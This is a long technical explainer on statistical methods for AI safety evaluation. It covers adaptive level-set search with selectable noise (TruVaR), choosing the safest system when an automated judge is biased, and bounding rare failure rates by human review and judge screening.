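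Bogunovic and colleagues designed Truncated Variance Reduction (TruVaR) for this kind of search. The algorithm takes one reading at a time, where a reading is any noisy measurement of a condition's score, such as the failure rate in a batch of outputs. For each reading, it chooses a condition and, if readings come at several prices, a noise level.

### How TruVaR chooses the next reading

TruVaR treats the unknown scores as a Gaussian process. Before any testing, each condition's score has a normal distribution, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and a function called the kernel gives the correlation between any two scores. A reading in one condition therefore also provides information about others. If the evaluator takes a reading with noise variance σ² in condition x, the remaining uncertainty about condition y, measured as a variance, falls by

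Cov(x, y)² / (Var(x) + σ²).

With σ² = 0.05, one reading reduces the variance in the tested condition from 1 to 1 − 1/1.05, or 0.048. If an untested neighbouring condition has a correlation of 0.8 with the tested one, its variance falls to 1 − 0.64/1.05, or 0.39. The formula doesn't depend on the result of the reading, so before spending anything, TruVaR can calculate how much each possible reading would reduce the variance.

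After each reading, TruVaR gives every condition an interval of √β standard deviations on either side of its estimated score. A condition counts as exceeding the limit if its whole interval is above the limit, and as within the limit if its whole interval is below. All other conditions stay in the undecided set, M. The multiplier √β has to be larger than the usual 1.96 because all the intervals must contain the true scores after every reading. For 100 conditions, 100 readings and a 5% chance of any mistake, the theoretical value is 5.9. The level-set experiments used a less cautious formula that gives about 3.7 in the same case.

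TruVaR also keeps a target, η, for the half-width of the undecided intervals. It buys the reading with the highest value of

(sum over y in M of [max(βv(y), η²) − max(βv′(y), η²)]) / price,

where v(y) is the current variance for condition y and v′(y) is the variance after the reading. The numerator is the useful reduction in uncertainty. Conditions outside M add nothing to it, and neither does making an interval narrower than the target. Once all the undecided intervals have reached the target, TruVaR lowers it, to a tenth of its previous value in the experiments, and continues.

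Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling, two popular rules for finding the best action, can't choose a noise level in this way because they rank actions only by how good they might be. *Information Directed Sampling and Bandits with Heteroscedastic Noise* (Kirschner and Krause, 2018) gives an example in which every action has two copies with the same expected reward but different noise levels, and neither rule favors the less noisy copy.

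### The guarantee for selectable noise

Suppose the evaluator can choose among K noise levels, where level k has variance σ²(k) and price c(k). Let T*(k) be the number of readings after which the theory guarantees an accuracy of ε when every reading uses level k. Corollary 3.2 of Bogunovic and colleagues states that TruVaR reaches this accuracy, with high probability, by the time its total spending is

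min over k of c(k) × T*(k).

An accuracy of ε means that every classified condition is on the correct side of the limit and every undecided one is within ε/2 of it. TruVaR's guarantee is therefore as good as the one for the best single noise level, and the evaluator doesn't need to know in advance which level is best.

For strict accuracy targets, the main term in T*(k) is proportional to σ²(k)/ε², so taking the minimum is close to applying the price-times-variance rule for a single average. The corollary compares only upper bounds on cost, so it doesn't prove that TruVaR will cost less than the best single level on any particular grid.

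### Mixing noise levels in an experiment

Bogunovic and colleagues tested the choice of noise levels on simulated scores over a 50 × 50 grid, setting the limit at 2.25 standard deviations above the average. The table lists the three kinds of reading available.

| Noise variance | Price | Price × variance | Variance left after one reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 15 | 0.000015 | 0.000001 |
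| 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.048 |

TruVaR started with noisy readings to explore the grid cheaply, then gradually moved to precise ones. On average over 100 trials, it spent about the same amount on each noise level, so about three-quarters of its readings were of the noisiest kind. Across the whole range of budgets, it classified conditions more accurately than any of three runs that each used only one level. Of those three, the run with the noisiest readings did well early on, and the run with the most precise readings did better later.

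The single-level runs used a different algorithm, called GCHK, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing. The two algorithms performed about equally well on measurements of chlorophyll in Lake Zürich when readings were noiseless and all cost the same. This suggests mixing accounts for much of the advantage, although the lake data posed a different problem.

For estimating a single average, the most precise reading would be better by a factor of several thousand under the price-times-variance rule. On the grid, a budget of 15 buys either one such reading in one condition or one noisy reading in each of seven. A noisy reading leaves a 95% interval of about ±0.43. Because the limit is so far above the average, only about 3% of conditions lie that close to it, so one noisy reading would usually be enough to tell which side of the limit a condition is on. For conditions near the limit,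 precise readings are much cheaper than repeated noisy ones. Reducing a condition's variance to 0.001 takes about 50 noisy readings, at a total cost of 100, or a single precise reading at a price of 10.

Mixing noisy and precise readings therefore helps when some conditions need more precision than others and precise readings come only in large, expensive units. If the evaluator could buy a small fraction of a precise reading at a proportional price, they would have no reason to buy noisy ones.

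### Later work on selectable noise

Repeating a measurement increases precision in small steps. *Adaptive Batching for Gaussian Process Surrogates* (Lyu and Ludkovski, 2020) uses the number of repeats to set the noise level. The average of ten repeats costs ten times as much as a single measurement and has a tenth of the variance, so cost times variance is the same for any number of repeats.

In a test with two input variables and 2,000 readings, always using ten repeats misclassified 1.9% of the test region. Five methods that varied the number of repeats misclassified between 1.8% and 2.2%, but ran in 8 to 14 seconds instead of 119. With six variables and 6,000 readings, varying the number of repeats saved even more computing time but raised the error from 3.0% to between 3.7% and 7.0%. An evaluator who can only choose how many judge labels to buy per condition should expect similarly little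 improvement in accuracy from varying that number.

Larger batches are better value when each condition has a setup cost. If preparing a condition costs $20 and each judge label costs $0.05, 100 labels cost $25 and 1,000 cost $70, so ten times the precision costs less than three times as much. *Batch Bayesian Optimization for Replicable Experimental Design* (2023) mentions setup costs as a reason to repeat measurements, and its method sets the number of repeats based on the noise in each condition.

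*Active learning for level set estimation under cost-dependent input uncertainty* (Inatsu, Karasuyama and colleagues, 2019) provides a cleaner test of mixing. It studies factory inspections in which a cheap instrument may measure the wrong spot on a part. In one simulation, the algorithm could choose among three levels of positioning accuracy and three levels of reading noise, with variances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 at costs of 1, 2 and 3. The algorithm was more accurate when it could use all nine combinations than when it was limited to any one of them, and here the fixed versions used the same kind of selection rule. A safety evaluator has a similar positioning problem when an automated prompt writer is meant to target one condition but sometimes produces prompts that belong to another.

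In materials science, *Measurements with noise* (Slautin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds measurement time to the settings that an automated experiment can adjust, so that the experiment can trade noise against time spent measuring.

*Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (2026) divides a budget between full evaluations and comparisons of two options. On a standard test function, its method bought no comparisons when they cost more than evaluations. As evaluations became relatively more expensive, it spent between 3% and 41% of the budget on comparisons. At one level of comparison noise, the final result was unusually poor because the method planned only one purchase ahead and kept buying comparisons of little use.

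TruVaR also plans only one purchase ahead. *A Finite-Horizon Approach to Active Level Set Estimation* (2023) plans over a longer horizon for a moving sensor, where each reading's cost depends on the distance travelled, and reports large reductions in both cost and error compared with TruVaR. Planning further ahead could help a safety evaluator if switching between conditions is expensive, as it may be when each one needs its own test environment.

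### A safety example with four conditions

Suppose an evaluator has 100 outputs from each of four conditions and wants to know which conditions have more than 10 failures. Human review costs $500 per condition and leaves no noise, because the reviewer in the running example is always right. The judge can score the same 100 outputs for $5.

Assume for now that the judge's sensitivity of 85% and false positive rate of 5% are known and hold in every condition. The evaluator can then estimate a condition's failure rate by subtracting 5 percentage points from the share of outputs the judge flags and dividing by 0.8. This estimate is right on average, with a typical error of about 3 points. Before testing, the evaluator expects failure rates to average 20%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and treats the conditions as unrelated.

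One judge reading reduces a condition's variance from 400 squared points to 400 × 9/409, or 8.8. This is a reduction of 78 squared points per dollar, compared with 0.8 for human review, so the evaluator starts by using the judge on every condition.

| Condition | Outputs flagged | Corrected failure rate | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 6 | 1.25% | 0% to 7% | Within the limit |
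| Role-play | 11 | 7.5% | 2% to 14% | Undecided |
| Encoded text | 25 | 25% | 19% to 31% | Exceeds the limit |
| Long conversations | 41 | 45% | 39% to 50% | Exceeds the limit |

Only the role-play condition needs human review, and the reviewers find 11 failures, just above the limit. The whole test costs $520, while human review of all four conditions would cost $2,000.

Human review is worth buying here because it removes all the noise from a fixed set of outputs. If each label instead came from a newly sampled output, price times variance would be 0.45 for human review and about 0.009 for the corrected judge. TruVaR would then never select human review, because its model does not include any bias that human review could correct.

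### Testing the assumptions on pass-or-fail data

TruVaR's guarantee assumes that the noise in each reading is independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and known variance. It also assumes that the evaluator knows the kernel and that readings have diminishing returns (submodularity). Pass-or-fail safety data can violate all of these assumptions.

**Known variance.** The variance of a failure rate depends on the rate itself, which the evaluator is trying to find. With 100 human labels on randomly sampled outputs, the typical error is 1 point at a failure rate of 1%, 3 points at 10% and 4.6 points at 30%. A simple solution is to use the variance at the limit for every condition. This is about right near the limit, where precision matters most. It overstates the variance for safer conditions and understates it for conditions well above the limit, but the latter are usually easy to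 classify.

The four-condition example allowed only one judge run per condition because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes on the same outputs. TruVaR would treat each rerun as independent evidence. If the judge flagged the same 11 role-play outputs every time, six runs costing $30 in total would shrink the interval enough for TruVaR to classify the condition as below the 10% limit, even though its true rate is 11%.

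A judge can also make the same mistake across several conditions. If it misreads one prompting style, its readings for all ten topics in that style will be wrong in the same direction, and TruVaR will count them as ten independent pieces of evidence.

A batch of 100 labels at a 1% failure rate has a 37% chance of containing no failures, so its noise is far from normally distributed. Batches with at least ten expected failures come much closer. Lyu and Ludkovski tested noise with more extreme values than a normal distribution produces. Across repeated runs, the standard deviation of the error rate was 2.9 to 4.3 points under the usual normal model and 1.0 to 1.8 points under a model that allowed for extreme values.

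An evaluator can also model single pass-or-fail labels directly, by giving each condition a hidden, normally distributed score and converting it into a probability. *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (Letham, Guan and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to experiments on human perception, where each answer is right or wrong, to find the conditions in which people answer correctly 75% of the time. At that point a single answer has a standard deviation of 0.43, while the probability ranges only from 0.5 to 1. In a safety test, a single label at a 10% limit has a standard deviation of 0.3, three times the limit.

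With so much noise, choosing conditions adaptively can be worse than spreading tests evenly. On a problem with eight variables, Letham and colleagues found that three adaptive methods did no better than an evenly spread design. These methods kept testing conditions at the edges of the grid, where uncertainty was high but readings gave little information about other conditions. Methods that accounted for each reading's effect on the whole grid did best. The experiments didn't include TruVaR, which also adds up a reading's effects over all undecided conditions. An evaluator can check whether an adaptive method is worthwhile by simulating it and an even design on data from an earlier test.

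**Known similarity.** If the kernel overstates the similarity between conditions, TruVaR may clear a condition without testing it. In the example, a correlation of 0.99 between plain requests and another prompting style would let the judge's 1.25% reading put both below the 10% limit. A jailbreak that works only in the untested style would then go unnoticed. At $5 per condition, an evaluator can afford to require at least one judge reading for each.

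Bogunovic and colleagues leave the effects of a wrong kernel to future work. When they estimated the kernel during a search for good machine-learning settings, they let options that TruVaR had ruled out back into consideration as the estimates changed. Safety evaluators can likewise reconsider conditions that TruVaR has already classified.

**Diminishing returns.** Submodularity means that a reading never becomes more useful because the evaluator already has other readings. This fails when one measurement corrects another. Suppose a judge's reading is the sum of the true score and an unknown shift, each with variance 1. Measuring the shift alone gives no information about the true score. But if the evaluator already has the judge's reading, which reduces the score's variance to 0.5, measuring the shift reduces that variance to zero.

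Human labels used to measure a judge's bias work in the same way. A rule that values each purchase on its own can therefore undervalue these labels, even if the evaluator's model includes the bias. The evaluator should set aside money for a paired sample before the search begins.

### What a constant bias does near the limit

Violating the zero-mean assumption causes the most direct harm. Suppose the limit is 10% and the judge's estimate of the failure rate is 3 points too high in every condition. This has the same effect as lowering the limit to 7%, so every condition with a true rate between 7% and 10% is wrongly classified as over the limit. If the true rates of 100 conditions are evenly spread from 0% to 30%, that makes ten errors. A bias of 3 points in the other direction would clear every condition with a true rate between 10% and 13%, which is usually a worse mistake in a safety test.

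More judging makes these errors more likely. A condition that truly fails 8% of the time has an average reading of 11%. Its measured rate has about a 55% chance of being above the 10% limit with 100 judge labels, and over a 99.9% chance with 10,000. TruVaR also spends its budget on the wrong conditions. It takes most of its readings on conditions with true rates near 7%, because they appear to be at the limit, and it classifies conditions truly near 10% early, because they appear to be at 13%.

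To classify conditions correctly, an evaluator only needs to know the judge's bias at the limit. In the running example, the judge's reported rate is 13% when the true rate is at the 10% limit, and it rises with the true rate. With enough labels, comparing reported rates with 13% therefore puts every condition on the correct side of the limit, even though the bias is different at other failure rates. Comparing them with 10% would wrongly put conditions with true rates between 6.25% and 10% over the limit.

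The adjustment works only if the judge's error rates are the same in every condition. If its false positive rate is 10% instead of 5% for one prompting style, a reported rate of 13% in that style corresponds to a true rate of only 4%. Every condition in that style with a true rate between 4% and 10% would wrongly count as exceeding the limit. Human labels from that style would reveal the problem, but TruVaR's selection rule gives no reason to buy them, unlike the rules of methods that allow each cheap test to have a bias of up to a stated size.

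## Comparing systems when the cheap test is biased

Suppose a developer wants to release whichever of several candidate systems fails least often. It can give each candidate a cheap test, such as automated judging, or the full test, which is human review. Statisticians call this problem multi-fidelity best-arm identification, where each candidate is an arm and each version of the test is a fidelity. The developer aims to find the safest candidate at the lowest total cost, with at most a small chance δ of choosing the wrong one. A cheap test here can be wrong on average, unlike the unbiased readings that TruVaR chooses among.

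The theory limits how wrong it can be. Let θ_k be the true failure rate of system k, and θ_k(m) the rate that test m reports on average. The central assumption is that, for every system,

|θ_k(m) − θ_k| ≤ ζ(m).

The evaluator knows the bias bound ζ(m) and the price c(m) of every test in advance, and ζ is zero for the full test. Within the bound, the bias can go in either direction and differ between systems.

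### How bias shrinks the gap

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Fidelity Multi-Armed Bandits Revisited*, calculate how much of the difference between systems a biased test leaves usable. If system 1 is the safest and system 2 the next safest, the gap in test m is

Δ_k(m) = θ_k(m) − ζ(m) − θ_1 for every system except the safest, and

Δ_1(m) = θ_2 − θ_1(m) − ζ(m) for the safest.

The first line is the lowest true failure rate consistent with test m's average for system k, minus the safest system's true rate. If this difference is zero or negative, test m cannot rule out system k, however many outputs it scores.

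For normally distributed or pass-or-fail scores, Wang and colleagues prove that every method faces some problems on which its average total cost is at least

C × log(1/δ) × sum over systems of [the smallest c(m)/Δ_k(m)² among tests with a positive gap],

where C depends on the noise. Halving the gap quadruples the number of measurements, so the most efficient test for a system is the one with the highest Δ_k(m)/√c(m). A judge that costs a hundredth as much as human review, with equally noisy scores, is therefore worth using only if it leaves more than a tenth of the full gap.

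Suppose human review has already established that the current system fails 10% of the time, and a new candidate fails 18% of the time. If the judge's bias can be as large as ζ points, then in the worst case it reports a rate for the candidate that is ζ points too low. The evaluator doesn't know the direction of the bias, so they have to allow for the true rate being another ζ points lower, which leaves a gap of 8 − 2ζ. If ζ is 3, the judge reports 15%, so the true rate could be as low as 12%, only 2 points above the current system. Ruling out the candidate then takes 16 times as many labels as human review would need, but each label costs a hundredth as much, so the total cost is 16% of the cost of human review.

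If the judge tests both systems, its bias on each one affects the comparison. In the worst case, the reported rates differ by only 8 − 2ζ points. A difference in reported rates proves which system is safer only if it exceeds 2ζ, so the worst-case margin is 8 − 4ζ points. The table compares the two situations.

| Bias bound ζ (points) | Gap, current system's rate known | Judge's cost relative to human review | Margin, both systems judged | Judge's cost relative to human review |
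|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1% | 8 | 1% |
| 1 | 6 | 1.8% | 4 | 4% |
| 1.8 | 4.4 | 3.3% | 0.8 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 4% | 0 | cannot decide |
| 3 | 2 | 16% | none | cannot decide |
| 3.6 | 0.8 | 100% | none | cannot decide |
| 4 | 0 | cannot decide | none | cannot decide |

A small change in ζ can determine whether the automated judge is worth using. When the current system's failure rate is known, the judge is six times cheaper than human review at ζ = 3 and no cheaper at ζ = 3.6, and at ζ = 4 its results cannot show which system fails less often. The same figures apply when the judge tests both systems, if the evaluator knows beforehand that their failure rates differ by at least 8 points, because the sign of the reported difference is then enough to tell which rate is lower.

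The worst case may not occur. The judge in the running example overstates failure rates below 25%, so it would give the candidate a failure rate of 19.4%. With ζ = 3, the gap would be 6.4 points, and the judge would be enough to decide the comparison at about 1.6% of the cost of human review.

### The best test for each candidate

Wang and colleagues' lower bound understates how much bias adds to the cost of evaluation, because each gap compares one system's test result with another system's true rate. Poiani, Degenne and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Multi-Fidelity Best-Arm Identification*, derive a tighter bound by considering every set of true and reported rates that respects ζ and makes a different system the best. The evaluator needs enough evidence to rule out all of these alternatives. For two systems and a single test, the new bound is eight times the old one. With two tests, it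 can be higher by a further factor of up to the ratio of their prices, so the old bound can make a cheap test look far more useful than it is.

The difference matters because Wang and colleagues built their search methods around the old definition of the best test. One method keeps looking for the test with the highest Δ_k(m)/√c(m), while another stops once it finds one at least half as good. Both need an upper bound on the best system's score and a lower bound on the second-best system's.

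Poiani and colleagues tried these methods on two systems with true scores of 0.60 and 0.50, where higher is better. The cheap test reported 0.64 and 0.46 on average, and its bias bound ζ was 0.1. The reported difference of 0.18 was larger than the true difference of 0.10 but smaller than 2ζ, or 0.2, so cheap scores alone could not prove which system was better. A standard method that used only full tests finished at a cost of about 500,000. Wang and colleagues' first method had not stopped by a cost of about 10 million, and neither had 70% of the runs of their second method. Poiani and colleagues traced the problem to an error in the proof that these methods would stop.

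Their own algorithm, MF-GRAD, decides what share of the money to spend on each combination of system and test. It starts by trying every combination once, then repeats these steps:

1. From the results so far, find the most plausible alternative in which another system is the best.
2. Calculate how much evidence against that alternative another dollar would buy from each combination.
3. Shift spending towards the combinations that provide the most evidence, while still trying the others occasionally.
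4. Stop when the evidence against every alternative passes a threshold.

Poiani and colleagues prove that MF-GRAD's cost matches their lower bound as δ approaches zero. MF-GRAD requires the prices and bias bounds, but no prior limits on the top two scores.

One experiment shows why the best test can differ between systems. Four systems had true scores of 0.5 and a fifth had 0.6. The cheap test cost a tenth as much as the full test and understated every score by 0.1, the most its bias bound allowed. The best plan spent 9.6% of the budget on cheap tests for each of the four weaker systems and 61.5% on full tests of the strongest, so about 86% of all measurements were cheap.

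A weaker system scores 0.4 on the cheap test. Adding the maximum bias gives 0.5, its true score, so the cheap test can rule out the system as effectively as a full test. The strongest system scores 0.5 on the cheap test, which is consistent with a true score as low as 0.4, so this result can't show that the system is better than the others. Over 1,000 runs with δ at 1%, MF-GRAD cost less than a method that used only full tests. An earlier multi-fidelity method cost the most because it ran cheap tests first and then still used full tests to eliminate the weaker systems.

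With only two systems, the best plan almost always uses a single test for each. Poiani and colleagues first stated this result for any number of systems, then corrected it because their proof covers only two. They also suspect that finding the best test for each system can be harder than finding the best system, so an evaluator should not spend much on choosing the perfect test.

### Where the bias bound comes from

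All these methods take ζ as given, and no number of judge scores can determine it. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* with an example of two systems. The judge gives each system a score of 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The first system's outputs are worth 0.2 when the judge's score is 0 and 1.0 when it is 1, for an average of 0.6. The second system's outputs are worth 0 and 0.8, for an average of 0.4. If the two systems swapped places, the judge's scores would look the same. Any method that relies only on those scores must therefore choose the wrong system at least half the time in one of the two cases.

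The evaluator needs paired labels from each system, because labels from one don't establish the judge's bias on another. Suppose people review 200 judged outputs from each of two systems that fail 10% and 18% of the time. With the running example's judge, the true biases are 3 and 1.4 percentage points respectively, and each estimate has a typical error of nearly 2 points. A cautious upper limit on the bias would be 5 or 6 points, which is too high to distinguish the systems in the worst case.

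The evaluator learns more from the same human labels by using them directly to estimate the difference between the systems than by turning them into a bound on the judge's bias. With 400 labels and no judge, the estimate has a typical error of 3.4 points. If the judge also scores a very large number of outputs from each system, the tuned correction reduces the error to 2.3 points, so the 8-point difference would usually be clear. A bound computed from paired labels discards the direction of the bias, which the correction uses.

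A bound on the cheap test's bias can save money only if it doesn't require new labels on the systems being compared. Wang and colleagues suggest taking the bound from published benchmarks for tuning machine-learning models, where the cheap test is a shorter training run. A safety evaluator could use the largest bias that human review found in the judge on earlier systems, but would have to assume that the judge is no more biased on the new ones.

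### Protection against misleading cheap data

Without a bound on the bias, no method can use cheap data when they help and ignore them when they mislead. Yang, Tan and Cheung (2025) prove this in *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* for a tester who has old measurements of each option and can take new ones. Any method that saves enough new measurements when the old data are accurate must, on some other problem, need more than a method that ignores the old data. This remains true with unlimited old data.

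Their own method, LUCB-H, therefore requires a bound on the bias for each option. It calculates one confidence interval from new measurements alone and another from all the data, widened to allow for bias, and takes the tighter limit on each side. Even if the old data are misleading, the method needs a number of new measurements of the same order as it would without them. This holds only if the bound is valid. An evaluator who sets it too low could get a narrow interval around the wrong value.

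Similar problems arise in Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model to search many options for the best one. In *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources*, Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues (2022) tested a standard multi-fidelity method, which combines full measurements with cheaper ones from another source. In one test, each cheaper measurement cost a fifth as much as a full one. The method improved faster than a search using only full measurements when the cheaper source was informative, but it never caught up with that search within the budget tested when the source was an unrelated function. In another test, an irrelevant source cost 80% as much as a full measurement, and the method still spent 82% of its budget on it.

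Mikkola and colleagues add a safeguard that works alongside the usual method. In every round, a second, conservative search proposes a full measurement. The evaluator makes that measurement unless two conditions hold:

- The model that combines both sources can already predict the result of the proposed measurement with a standard deviation of at most c₁.
- The alternative measurement, usually a cheap one, should provide at least c₂ units of information per unit of cost.

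If both conditions hold, the evaluator takes the alternative measurement and gives the conservative search the model's prediction in place of a real result. This keeps the conservative search close to the path it would have taken without the cheap source.

A "no harm" theorem limits how much worse the final choice can be than the choice from full measurements alone. The limit holds with a probability the user can set, and a stricter c₁ lowers the limit. But the limit grows exponentially with the number of rounds, so Mikkola and colleagues consider it useful only for the first few. The theorem also assumes that the model correctly describes how the two sources are related. If the model overstates a judge's reliability, its predictions will look too certain and the safeguard may accept cheap scores it should reject.

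The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. The safeguard kept performance steady even when the researchers made the model overconfident in an irrelevant source. In a problem with one useful source and two poor ones, the standard methods sent about 40% of their queries to sources that were irrelevant or not worth their price, while the safeguarded versions largely avoided them. The safeguard can hurt performance when the cheap source is good. One safeguarded method fell behind its ordinary version in the second half of the budget when tuning a machine-learning model with an accurate cheap test.

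A simpler precaution is to check the cheap source before relying on it. *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research* (2024) recommends using the first measurements to see whether cheap results improve predictions of expensive ones, with R² as a guide. For a safety judge, this means repeating the pilot's correlation check for each system. It can't replace a check for bias, because a judge can correlate highly with human reviewers on both systems and still be harsher on one.

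### Choosing a system with corrected scores

Recent methods need no bias bound because they pair the judge with human labels throughout the comparison. *Best-Arm Identification with Generative Proxy* (Ma, Qin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the evaluator can run the cheap scorer often enough to know its average for each option. The tuned correction then multiplies the noise variance of each expensive measurement by 1 − ρ², however biased the scorer is.

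The evaluator has to estimate ρ from the same expensive measurements that decide the comparison. If the estimate is too high, the results look more precise than they are, and the evaluator may stop the comparison too early. Ma and colleagues' algorithm, PROBE, therefore uses an upper limit on the remaining variance instead of the estimate. In a replay of car-loan pricing data, it reduced the number of expensive measurements by up to 61%, and saved more when the correlation was higher. Its guarantee assumes normally distributed results with a known variance, so it doesn't directly cover rare pass-or-fail outcomes.

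Ao and colleagues let the evaluator choose which outputs people review. Their method, PP-LUCB, corrects the judge's average for each system using Zrnic and Candès's weighting for unequal review probabilities. It concentrates on the apparent leader and its closest rival, and stops when the leader's confidence interval no longer overlaps any other system's. The intervals remain valid however often the evaluator checks them. A March 2026 version of the paper reported that the method chose the best support-ticket classifier in all 40 trials and cut human review costs by about 90%. In simulations, targeting the reviews cut total cost by 48% to 50% compared with reviewing outputs at a uniform rate.

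The November 2026 version is less favourable to PP-LUCB. In a simulation with four systems, none of 1,000 runs had stopped after 2,000 rounds. The intervals are very wide because they allow for the largest correction the minimum review probability permits. With a 10% minimum and δ at 5%, the published formula would require about two million judged outputs per system to confirm an 8-point difference, with people reviewing at least 200,000 of them. An ordinary comparison with a sample size fixed in advance would usually need only a few hundred human labels per system.

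Evaluators can save much more human labeling when each label scores several systems at once. Ao and colleagues compared four combinations of model and prompt that sorted 385 queries from bank customers by intent. Labeling a query's correct intent shows which of the four were right, but it can't affect their ranking if all four agree. The four disagreed on only 47 queries. To find a system within one percentage point of the best, random sampling from all 385 took an average of 222 labels, while sampling only from the disagreements took 28. Using the judge's confidence and earlier results to choose among the disagreements reduced that to 24, so most of the saving came from skipping queries on which all four agreed.

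An evaluator comparing filters that classify prompts as harmful or harmless could use the same approach. It doesn't work when each system writes its own response to a dangerous request, because a verdict on one response can't be used to score another. In one such test, each human preference applied to only one pair of MT-Bench responses, and using a judge to plan the labelling reduced the cost by only 3%.

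## Estimating rare failures

Some failures matter even if they occur only once in 10,000 outputs. A system that answers a million requests a day would produce about 100 of them daily. Variance formulas built for averages are a poor guide for failures this rare because they measure error in percentage points. If people review 10,000 outputs, the standard error of the estimated failure rate is only 0.01 percentage points, but that is as large as the failure rate itself.

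Unless the sample is large, estimating a rare failure rate by human review has a higher mean squared error than guessing zero. If the true failure rate is θ, guessing zero has a squared error of θ², and reviewing n outputs has a mean squared error of about θ/n, which is larger until n reaches 1/θ. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, an evaluator would have to spend $50,000 on 10,000 human labels to match the guess.

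Relative error, the standard error divided by the failure rate, is more informative. It is about 1/√(nθ), or one over the square root of the expected number of failures. Reducing it to 10% takes about 100 failures, which at this rate requires a million human labels, costing $5 million. The usual confidence interval is also unreliable when failures are this rare. If reviewers find none, the estimated variance is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

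### What zero failures show

An evaluator who finds no failures can still calculate an upper bound. If the true rate is θ, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent outputs is (1 − θ)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Other confidence levels change only the constant. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control policies for simulated robots, uses 90% confidence, so 45 runs without a failure are enough to bound the failure rate at 5%.

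Many safety tests are too small to provide much information about rare failures. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a result with no failures gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, or about 1 in 174. Kaur calculates that a system failing once in 1,000 outputs would have a 59% chance of showing no failures on a test of this size. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 95%.

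To bound the failure rate at 1 in 10,000, people must review about 30,000 outputs without finding a failure, which costs $150,000 in the running example. Each failure they find raises the number of outputs they must review.

| Failures found | 95% upper bound | Outputs needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 | Cost of human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 | $150,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,400 | $237,000 |
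| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 | $315,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 77,500 | $388,000 |

A system can miss the target even when its true failure rate is below the limit. One that fails once in 20,000 outputs has only a 22% chance of producing 30,000 outputs without a failure. The evaluator should therefore choose a sample large enough to meet the target even with a few failures. Adding outputs after each failure until the bound meets the target would make the stated 95% confidence too high.

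A regulator may need even more test outputs if a mistaken release would be much worse than an unnecessary delay. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks a system is equally likely to fail once in 10,000 outputs or once in 20,000, and who regards releasing it at the higher failure rate as 100 times as bad as delaying it unnecessarily. The regulator would need about 92,000 outputs without a failure before approving the release.

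These figures assume independent outputs. If 30,000 prompts come from 3,000 templates with ten variations each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, the prompts provide roughly as much information as 15,800 independent ones. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

Evaluators also need to state whether they are counting prompts or responses. In Anthropic's report on Claude 2, 4 of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the failure rate per prompt. The test drew five responses per prompt, but the report did not give the number of bad responses, so Kaur could not calculate a failure rate per response.

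### Screening with the judge

A cheaper approach is to have the judge score all 30,000 outputs and have people review every output it flags. Judging costs $1,500. With a false positive rate of 5%, the judge flags about 1,500 acceptable outputs, and reviewing them costs another $7,500. The total is $9,000 instead of $150,000.

If reviewers confirm no failures among the flags, the 3/n bound applies only to failures the judge catches. These occur at a rate of sθ, where s is the judge's sensitivity, so the bound on the failure rate is

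θ ≤ 3/(ns).

The next table shows what a bound of 1 in 10,000 costs at different sensitivities.

| Sensitivity | Outputs to judge | Cost of judging and reviewing flags |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30,000 | $9,000 |
| 85% | 35,300 | $10,600 |
| 50% | 60,000 | $18,000 |
| 10% | 300,000 | $90,000 |

Screening is cheaper than full review at any sensitivity above 6%, but the evaluator has to know the judge's sensitivity to calculate the bound. Someone who assumes 85% when the judge catches only 50% of failures would report a bound of 1 in 10,000 when the data support only 1.7 in 10,000.

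A pilot on randomly sampled outputs can hardly measure the judge's sensitivity at this failure rate, because finding 50 failures would take about 500,000 human labels, or $2.5 million. Reviewing a sample of passed outputs also removes the saving from automated judging, because people would need to review about 30,000 of them to show that missed failures occur less than once in 10,000 outputs.

The remaining option is to test the judge on failures from another source. Similarly, Kaur recommends that red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful outputs, first try their procedure on a model known to have the dangerous capability. An evaluator could collect failing outputs from a deliberately unsafe version of the system and count how many the judge flags. If it flags 17 of 20, the 95% lower limit on its sensitivity is 66%, and 30,000 outputs with no confirmed failures then give an upper limit on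 the failure rate of about 1.5 in 10,000. Because this calculation combines two 95% limits, its overall confidence is only guaranteed to be at least 90%. It also assumes that the judge catches the system's own rare failures as often as the collected ones.

Comparing two systems' failure rates requires less information about the judge than estimating either rate. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports that its judge missed many of the responses it was meant to detect but raised few false alarms, so the paper treats its overall rate of 10.91% as a lower bound. It also notes that when outcomes are rare and the judge is equally sensitive in two groups, the sensitivity cancels from the ratio of their rates. Once people have removed the false alarms, an evaluator can use the same argument to estimate how many times more often one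 system fails than another.

### Why human review of flags is necessary

Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If nobody reviews the flags, a judge with a 1% false positive rate produces an estimate of about 1%, which is about a hundred times too high. The judge in the running example has a 5% false positive rate, so its estimate would be about five hundred times too high.

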